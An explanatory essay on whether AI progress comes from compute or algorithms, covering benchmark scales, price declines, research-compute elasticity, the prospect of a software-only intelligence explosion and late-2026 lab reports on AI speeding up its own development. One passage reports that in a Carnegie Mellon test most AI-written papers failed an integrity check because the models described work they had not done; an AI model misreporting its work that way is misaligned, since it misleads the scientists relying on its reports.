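Filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Patel and Han also think that many of the newer recipes not only saved compute but also kept training from breaking down as models grew, which made large compute budgets usable. A test at 10^19 FLOP does not measure that second benefit.

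Better data is hard to classify as progress in either compute or algorithms. Filtering web pages takes some ingenuity, but it is not the missing idea that McCarthy or Byrnes had in mind. Some improvements in data also rely on compute that the usual estimates leave out. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's output. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That reduction of about 30-fold excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

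### Test scores and prices

Prediction error is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what a model can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) instead combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. It rated each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, which made it possible to compare models that had never taken the same test. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

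They assumed that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. To estimate the slope without mixing in algorithmic progress, they used families of models that Meta had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. The average slope was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 to the score. With no other improvements, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have taken about 500 times more compute.

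The most capable models improved by about 0.297 a year beyond what their extra compute explained. That is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The equivalent gain was ninefold a year for the models with the best algorithms for their time.

The uncertainty is very large because the slope comes from only three families of four models each. The flattest slope implies a 20-fold gain a year, and the steepest implies a fourfold gain. Including statistical error, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold a year. The method also assumes that gains don't depend on scale, because there was too little data to test this.

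The estimated rate of algorithmic progress can depend heavily on the performance level researchers choose. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed to recognize images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy, which only the newest models could reach, halved every 0.67 months.

The fastest rate of progress comes from estimates of price. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell by a factor of about 13 each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

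This measures the cost of running a model, not of training it. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the calculation includes how many tokens a model uses to answer, and assumes a customer who always switches to the cheapest option. The price of computing fell by a factor of about 1.5 each year from 1940 to 2001. If that rate continued, cheaper computing would explain only about a sixth of the fall in price, measured in logarithms. Algorithms don't explain all of the rest, because competition also lowers prices. Prices fell by 66% a quarter just after a model first reached a given score and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance. One reader pointed out that AI companies also sell at a loss.

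| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | training compute for a given prediction error | 2.8-fold |
| The same, with Whitfill's first-pass correction | the same | about 1.1-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | the same, extrapolated from small models | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | training compute for a given score on easy tests, at 10^19 FLOP | 1.6-fold |
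| Ho and colleagues (2025) | training compute for a given capability across 38 benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Roodman and Bye | price of running a model that reaches a given score | 13-fold |

The rows measure different things, so they contradict one another less than they seem to. The 13-fold fall in price, for example, is not an estimate of how fast training algorithms improve. Epoch AI's own best guess for training is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That estimate includes better data and the newer methods that teach models to reason.

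### Why no single percentage is right

Suppose compute grows 100-fold and better algorithms make each FLOP ten times as useful. Effective compute then rises from 1 to 1,000, an increase of 999. More compute alone would have added 99, and better algorithms alone would have added 9. The other 891 appear only when both change, so there is no obvious way to divide them between compute and algorithms.

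Logarithms can divide the credit between compute and algorithms only if the algorithms are equally useful at every compute budget. In that case, a 100-fold gain from compute is two orders of magnitude and a tenfold gain from algorithms is one, so compute gets two thirds of the credit. The same calculation gives compute 58% for the million-fold and 22,000-fold figures. If the algorithms' benefit grows with compute, the split depends on which change comes first.

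The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted show how much difference this makes. They give the following errors above the floor, with the right-hand column extrapolated:

| | 10^16 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.31 |
| Modern transformer | 2.80 | 0.76 |

Moving from the top left to the bottom right divides the error by 4.4. Switching to the transformer first divides the error by 1.2, and adding the compute then divides it by 3.7. Adding the compute first divides the error by 2.6, and switching to the transformer then divides it by 1.7. In logarithms, the transformer gets 12% of the credit in the first order and 37% in the second. A Shapley calculation would average these to about a quarter, but that average is only a convention for sharing credit.

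*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 100 changes nothing, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 100 as well brings capability to 10,000. In that order, algorithms appear to have contributed nothing, but if compute had grown first, capability would have reached only 1,000 until the algorithms improved.

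It is still possible to compare the effect of changing only compute with that of changing only algorithms. On these curves, an old LSTM with a 2023 compute budget has less than half the error of a modern transformer with a millionth of that budget. This suggests that compute mattered more, and it is the kind of comparison Christiano wanted for chess. The result is fairly robust, since even a much better small transformer would be unlikely to make up a million-fold difference in compute. It also agrees with Ho and colleagues' finding that scale contributed more than half of the improvement in nearly every comparison. But spending on compute grew extraordinarily fast during this period. If budgets had grown only tenfold, algorithms would have looked far more important.

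The shares of past progress that came from compute and from algorithms are a poor guide to which will produce the next improvement. If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, algorithmic progress would slow sharply once compute budgets stopped growing. As some evidence against this, Epoch AI notes that models had recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little. It thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

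## Whether finding better algorithms itself takes compute

If AI researchers can tell good ideas from bad ones only by running experiments, and those experiments take a lot of compute, a shortage of compute will look like a shortage of ideas. People who think that ideas are the bottleneck usually assume instead that researchers could find them on the machines they have.

### What 36 innovations cost to find

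In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models with unusually detailed documentation. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in the initial training of these models or their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware.

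| Innovation | What it does | FLOP for the experiments | Hardware speed, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 2.3 × 10^13 |
| Transformer (2017) | architecture based on attention | 4 × 10^19 | 8.5 × 10^13 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | keeps signals between layers at a steady size | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^14 |
| ZeRO (2020) | spreads training across many chips | negligible | 5 × 10^16 |
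| FlashAttention (2022) | calculates attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^15 |

The transformer's inventors used eight GPUs. A single RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate, could repeat all their experiments in under six days at its peak speed. A 1-MIPS machine, the kind AI researchers had in the 1980s, would need more than a million years. Finding the most important architecture of recent times therefore took little compute by 2017 standards, but nobody could have found it by the same route 30 years earlier.

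Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP to develop, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and a short run was enough to test them. Some still needed many chips. Developing ZeRO, for example, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

For the other innovations, the FLOP used in experiments grew 2.53-fold a year and the speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold. Computing per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. But the compute used to train leading models grew 3.6-fold a year after 2020, according to Epoch AI, so the experiments behind an innovation took less and less compute relative to training a leading model.

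Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a legal limit on compute. About half could have been developed under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. If the growth continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That is still 10 to 100 times less compute than the largest developers used to train a model in 2025.

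These figures leave out failed experiments, earlier work that a paper built on, and later tests at larger scale, which together may be large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. But researchers under a cap would have tried to use less compute by running smaller tests and stopping unpromising ones sooner.

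A count of innovations also gives a small improvement the same weight as the transformer. The transformer would have fit easily within the eight-H100 cap, but researchers under that cap could not have found out how much more it helps with more compute.

### Two inputs that replace each other, and two that don't

Barnett's catalogue records how much compute researchers used, but not whether more or better researchers could have managed with less. Economists measure how readily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, σ is the percentage by which a company will increase its compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

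A standard formula turns research compute K and research labour L into research output:

output = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

(At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K × L.) If K and L both start at 1, output is also 1. The table shows how output changes when labour grows and compute stays the same.

| Research labour | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
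|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 100 | 2.00 |

When σ is 2, a hundred times as much labour makes up for a lack of compute quite well, but when σ is 0.5, output can at most double, however many researchers a laboratory hires. If AI research is like the last column, ideas and compute are not really rival explanations, because neither is much use without the other.

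*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It compares changes in each company's research compute per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of renting GPUs. The resulting estimate of 2.58 suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

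They then changed one assumption and used the number of experiments near the size of the largest models as the input, because researchers may need bigger experiments to learn anything useful about bigger models. With this change, the estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

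The same spending history can fit opposite conclusions about whether compute and researchers' labour can replace each other. Suppose the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth, the largest training runs use 100 times as many FLOPs, and wages stay the same. An experiment at the scale of the largest models then costs ten times more. If a company's spending on compute grows faster than its wage bill, it may have switched from labour to compute because FLOPs became cheaper, or it may have kept paying for large experiments as they became more expensive because its research required them.

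Whitfill and Wu point out that taking the size of training runs into account changed the estimate greatly, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. But the second estimate also has a serious weakness. They had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of their equation, and the number of large experiments is constant by assumption. The one-third figure comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% went to experiments, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of research. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same over the decade, but nobody knows whether it did.

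They describe their results as similar in every check they ran, but in one, calculating the price of compute differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. The data are too limited to choose between the columns of the table. A later model of automated research, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), acknowledges that compute for experiments could be a bottleneck but leaves it to future work.

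### Whether AI could speed itself up on fixed hardware

The value of σ matters most for a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms, the better algorithms make them better researchers, and progress keeps speeding up without any new chips. Such an acceleration would be strong evidence that algorithms matter more than hardware.

Sceptics reply that machine learning depends on experiments, so even a million automated researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. They could make their experiments more efficient, but only up to a point, and each new discovery would take more experiments than the last because the easiest discoveries are made first. Progress on fixed hardware would therefore slow.

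Whitfill and Wu's equations give the same result when σ is below 1. Total research effort then has an upper limit, so growth can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one proportionally easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible because, if it were true, human researchers working alone would also have produced runaway progress.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson takes the objection seriously but is mostly unconvinced. Epoch AI had made it more precise by using an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing. Davidson calculated the fastest progress that different elasticities would allow if compute stayed fixed and the supply of researchers became unlimited. He expressed the elasticities in terms of r, which the table converts to σ.

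| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Economists' estimates for other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which implies maximum speeds of about 2 to 100 times today's. Davidson finds any limit below 10 times implausible because unlimited brilliant researchers could design much better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop the bad ones early and optimize every part of the system. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. This is a reasonable argument for doubting figures from manufacturing, but the limit of 10 is Davidson's own judgement, based partly on conversations with AI researchers.

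He also objects to extrapolating the formula so far. Most estimates come from settings where labour per unit of capital varied about twofold, while an acceleration would increase it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee.

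Davidson's most interesting reply is that better algorithms increase the number of experiments a laboratory can run, even if its supply of chips is fixed. An algorithm that is twice as efficient allows twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Davidson also rejects the objection that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. The number of these that the world could run fell over the previous decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. Davidson argues that this should have slowed algorithmic progress if such experiments were essential, but progress did not slow.

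Barnett's figures support the same conclusion, since the experiments behind published innovations also grew more slowly than the largest models. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero but weaker evidence against one of 0.7, because companies hired many more researchers over the same years, which could have hidden a milder shortage. Measurements of algorithmic progress are also too uncertain to rule out a modest slowdown.

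He also argues, less convincingly, that a laboratory with enough AGIs could in principle simulate the experiment by having them do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Their thinking would also take compute, presumably far more than the experiment it replaced.

Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of compute makes little difference until research labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. He gives a 10% to 40% chance of a software-only acceleration, in which effective training compute grows by at least five orders of magnitude within a year on existing hardware.

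### Algorithms that laboratories found because they were growing

Better algorithms, once found, may not improve results until training compute grows, as in the min(A, T) × T formula and Gundlach and colleagues' measurements. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the source of that formula, suggests that laboratories may have found such algorithms because they were scaling up. A company that expects to have several times more compute next year looks for methods that will work well at that size, and it has the machines to test them. It has little reason to optimize for a small, fixed amount of compute. Researchers who faced a lasting limit might develop quite different algorithms, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If so, the history of the past decade exaggerates how much algorithms depend on compute. Nobody has tested this on a large scale, because no leading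 laboratory has had to stop increasing its compute.

The paper also estimates whether the cycle of AI improving AI already sustains itself. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks. One point on the index corresponds to about 15% more effective compute. Judging by past growth rates, raising research effort by a given percentage eventually improves algorithms by about the same percentage. A model that is one point better therefore has to raise research effort by at least 15% to produce the next one-point gain.

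The observed figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them about four times as productive over roughly that period. That is a productivity gain of about 9% per point (1.09^16 is about 4), and the fourfold figure is probably too high. But the effect seems to be growing. The calculation also assumes that algorithmic gains don't depend on scale.

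More compute does not always help automated researchers. The paper describes an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers, however, kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

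*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, tested agents on the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute and model use. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both of the agents' attempts. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day. They failed for lack of judgement, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the attempts.

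### What laboratories reported in late 2026

The most detailed evidence from inside a laboratory is METR's review of Anthropic, published on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

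If training compute kept growing at its old pace, algorithms and data must have improved at more than 1.9 times their old rate. On Epoch AI's industry-wide figures, compute had supplied about 54% of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms, and algorithms 46%, so algorithmic progress would have had to run about three times as fast as before (0.54 + 0.46 × 3 = 1.92). With σ at 0.5, output cannot triple on fixed compute, so the finding is evidence against a bottleneck that severe. The argument fails if Anthropic's compute for experiments also grew faster than usual, which METR's statement about training compute does not rule out.

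In informal polls, staff gave much higher figures, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR regarded this as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, progress would not speed up by the same factor. The LessWrong post *if mythos actually made anthropic employees 4x more* explains that if a company widens its tightest bottleneck fourfold, the next tightest still limits its speed. In an earlier note, METR (2026) guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace, because research depends on compute as well as labour. The formula gives a similar result when σ is 1, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9.

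METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But its view of these obstacles had changed several times during the review, and it had little confidence in the conclusion. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

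Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which seems to conflict with Google's claim of self-improving AI. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human work, and people remained essential for choosing directions and designing experiments. The company's index of Gemini's abilities had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

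In *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, Mathur (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's new head, told the Financial Times in late November that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities. According to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026), this was only part of his explanation, and he did not say how large the effect was.

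Both statements could be true. Google released three more Gemini 4 models around or after the October report, and AI can contribute a lot to research without making progress faster than its earlier trend. The index had risen 30% faster since April, which might be a real acceleration, though a few months of data could not confirm it. But the interview, unlike the October report, contains no measurements, and it comes from an executive with a product to promote. Google's clearest explanation so far for an unusually strong model is that it used more compute.

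When research is automated, its labour also uses compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A Google manager said that a team that refines models after their initial training had begun asking for time on Argon instead of raw chips. Such a team can use the same compute to run more experiments or to think harder about which ones to run.

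## Whether today's architecture would reach AGI with more compute

Most leading models are still transformers, nine years after the architecture appeared. If transformers could reach AGI just by being made larger and run for longer, compute would be the only remaining obstacle. Several prominent researchers think this wouldn't be enough, but they disagree about what is missing.

### What transformers can do in late 2026

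OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve some long-open problems. That month OpenAI also published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, or about a century of work for one agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. If Buckmaster is right, the solution relied on an important idea from people as well as on compute for the labour. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had used as an example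 of how long people can miss a hard idea.

Software projects have grown in a similar way. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days. The system boots on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network. The project would have taken about 22 years of agent time if every subagent had worked the whole time, which is unlikely.

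Some people think that AGI has arrived, or nearly has. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said so when Astra came out. Ethan Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. When he asked Fable to turn a small light-up keyboard into a games console, it worked out how to control the keys by reading the code of two apps, then wrote six games. But Mollick also found important areas where it fell well behind people, and his definition leaves out the physical world and most whole jobs.

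It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from scale, because Astra's scores reflect both more compute and a modest change in architecture. Latent Space calls Astra the first model from Stargate, OpenAI's giant data-centre project, and also describes it as "lightly looped". A looped transformer runs some of its layers more than once. A 50-layer model that runs ten layers twice does 20% more computation on each token without needing memory for more weights.

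Progress has not slowed so far. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above the recent trend and five points above the previous record, held by Astra. At 15% more effective compute per point, a five-point gain corresponds to about a doubling of training compute.

### Reasoning models as a test case

Before late 2024, most chatbots answered immediately. A transformer does about the same amount of computation for every token it writes, so a hard question got little more computation than an easy one. Kimi K3, for example, uses 104 billion parameters per token, which takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. A ten-token answer takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP, while 10,000 tokens of written reasoning take 2 × 10^15. Writing out the reasoning also lets the model store intermediate results.

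Asking a model to write more did not by itself make it reason well, so developers also used reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. They gave a model problems with checkable answers, let it attempt each one many times, and adjusted its weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. Sutton and Andrew Barto had already described one of the method's main algorithms in the 1980s, as the AI news site Transformer notes in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026).

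Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. Suppose a small model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts, while a large one solves it once in ten. The large model produces 1,000 times as many successes from the same number of attempts. This may be why reinforcement learning did so little for earlier language models, which first had to improve through ordinary scaling until they occasionally succeeded by luck.

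Bogaart and colleagues report that scores on the index have risen faster since developers added reasoning. The episode gives each side some support:

| Fact about reasoning models | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Developers needed a new training recipe | algorithms |
| Models improved in a year when training compute grew little | algorithms |
| The recipe drew on ideas from the 1980s | compute, because an old idea began to work on larger models |
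| A stronger starting model gives more successes to learn from | compute |
| Longer working gives better answers | compute, at inference |
| The transformer stayed | the view that no new architecture is needed |

Larger models alone did not produce these abilities, but producing them did not require replacing the transformer either. "Today's architecture" can therefore mean either the transformer itself or the transformer combined with today's training methods. A transformer might never reach AGI with today's methods but might reach it with a method that nobody has tried yet.

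### What the sceptics think is missing

Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is often cited by people who believe in scaling, yet he doubts that language models lead to AGI. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to imitate what people would say, whereas an intelligent system should learn from the consequences of its actions. He also argued that they lack a goal in the world by which to judge whether they acted well. Reinforcement learning partly answers this objection, since a model is rewarded for solving a mathematics problem correctly. But this training happens before release, and the weights then stay fixed however much the model is used. Sutton's criticism that the leading models don't keep learning from their own experience is therefore still fair.

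Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of AlexNet's developers, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalize much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every known technique. He expected a student who did nearly as well after 100 hours to have the better career. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". He therefore sees an unsolved problem in how models learn, but expects that solving it will take a lot of compute.

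Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is working on world models. These systems learn how the world behaves and can predict the results of an action before taking it. LeCun's design, JEPA, predicts a compressed description of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. In a video of a car on a windy street, for example, nobody can predict how each leaf will move. A system that has to predict every pixel wastes computation on the leaves, while JEPA can ignore them and track the car. A robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, moved unfamiliar objects on command.

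LeCun said in 2025 that scaling language models would not produce human-level AI. Fable 5.2's results in robotics weaken one reason for believing this, because they show that a general model evidently can acquire some practical knowledge of objects and movement. Hindustan Times reports that it scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, while Fable 5.1, its predecessor from two months earlier, scored 27.6%. Fable 5.2 did better than most systems designed to control robots, even on tasks that Anthropic had never explicitly trained it to do. However, simulated tasks are easier than real ones, and a better method could still score much higher. V-JEPA 2 also uses transformers, so LeCun mainly objects to what developers train models to predict.

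François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, which he considers the core of intelligence. In the third version, the player must work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. A forum user replying to intenex quotes Chollet as writing in February 2026 that leading models did very badly on it and that he expected them to master it in about a year. Astra scored 99.9% seven months later, in September. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* also gives scores on the second version of 95% for Astra and 90% for Fable 5.1.

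MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, points out that OpenAI ran Astra with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between moves, and compared it with older models that had no such help. Astra was efficient in its number of moves, but it may have done an enormous amount of computation before each one. The foundation warned that mastering the test does not prove general intelligence, and Chollet had acknowledged that laboratories might target the test directly. His definition of intelligence may still be right, but his tests no longer show that language models fall short of it.

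Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic AI. A symbolic rule can apply exactly to every case. Long multiplication, for example, works for numbers of any length, whereas a network that learned from short examples may fail on long ones. Today's agents get around some of these failures by writing and running programs, and OpenAI used a proof checker to verify its mathematics. These combinations partly fit Marcus's prediction, but the symbolic part is ordinary software that a transformer writes or operates, and the transformer itself did not have to change.

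In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (March 2026), Marcus presented a remark by OpenAI's chief executive as an admission that scaling is not enough. Altman had said he would bet that there is another architecture that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. He did not say in the quoted remark that AGI depends on finding it. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 350-fold with a 2023 budget. Another gain that large would equal about four and a half years of growth in training compute at the pace seen after 2020. That would be extremely valuable, but it could only bring forward what a larger transformer would have done later.

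### What the best models still do badly

In 2026 Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. When its researcher Anson Ho first tried this in February, the models failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models averaged 65% of the marks. It explains that ordinary benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and usually give the model all the information it needs, while real work often involves finding out what is relevant.

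*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results, in which none of the six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task. On average, Fable 5.2 got 82% of the marks and GPT-6.2 Astra got 65%, although they were about level on the capabilities index. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. thezvi makes a similar complaint in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writing that Astra could solve extremely hard problems but had trouble working out what a user wanted.

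Other tests of long assignments gave lower scores. The Remote Labor Index gives agents freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a paid professional's. Human Progress reports that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 8.3%, and Fable 5 reached 16.1%. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, a November 2026 test of tasks lasting up to eight hours. One task is to find the important facts about a private equity deal in about 2,000 files. The best model completed 12% of the work overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

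Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine models 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. The models had powerful computers, internet access and no time limit. Inc. Russia reports that none of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems, and 114 failed a scientific integrity check, mostly because the models described work they had not done. More time did not seem to help, since DeepSeek V4 Pro worked for 19.5 hours on average and did poorly, while GPT-6 Astra did best with a median of 1.3 hours. But these are different models, so the comparison can't show how Astra would have done with more time. Astra also judged the papers, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two thirds of the time.

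| Test | What a model has to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | learn unfamiliar games | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | solve research-level mathematics problems | 98% |
| Epoch AI's own work | do staff tasks to an employee's standard | 82% of the marks, but no task up to standard |
| RoboDojo | control a simulated two-armed robot | 64.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | match a professional on freelance projects | 16.1% |
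| GDPx | complete assignments of up to eight hours | 12% |
| Carnegie Mellon's test | write a sound paper on an open scientific problem | none of 135 |

Today's models get their high scores mostly on tasks that a program can mark. Reinforcement learning works best on those tasks because the developer can automatically reward a correct proof or a finished game. Nobody has an equally reliable automatic test of whether a research plan is original or whether an assistant understood its instructions. Today's weaknesses may therefore come largely from a lack of good training signals, which neither more compute nor a new architecture would provide by itself.

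Continual learning is a clearer gap. A released model can learn something new only by keeping it in its context window (the text it can take into account at once) or in notes that it rereads later. Astra's window holds 1,050,000 tokens, according to Journal du Net. At four characters per token, that is about 4.2 million characters. Mahoney estimated that a person hears and reads a billion characters by adulthood, or about 137,000 a day over 20 years. The window could hold about a month of what a person hears and reads. That may be enough for a new employee's instructions, but not for the experience of someone who has held a job for years.

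Commenters on Astral Codex Ten disagreed about how serious this gap is. One cited Byrnes's view that developers cannot turn a system trained to imitate people into a real continual learner. Another thought the difficulty was mostly economic, because each customer would need to train a separate copy of the model and start again when the developer released a better one a few months later. A third said that continual learning is useful only if it is fast. A model that learned 100 times more slowly than a person might need to see a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five or ten.

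People also need far less data than today's AI systems. One learner passed a driving test after 50 hours of supervised practice, or 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far, plus billions more in simulation. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because a teenager has already spent 16 years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. The gap is similar for language. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 60,000 times as much text as the billion characters a person takes in. It also learned far more facts than any person knows, so not all of that text was used to learn what a person learns.

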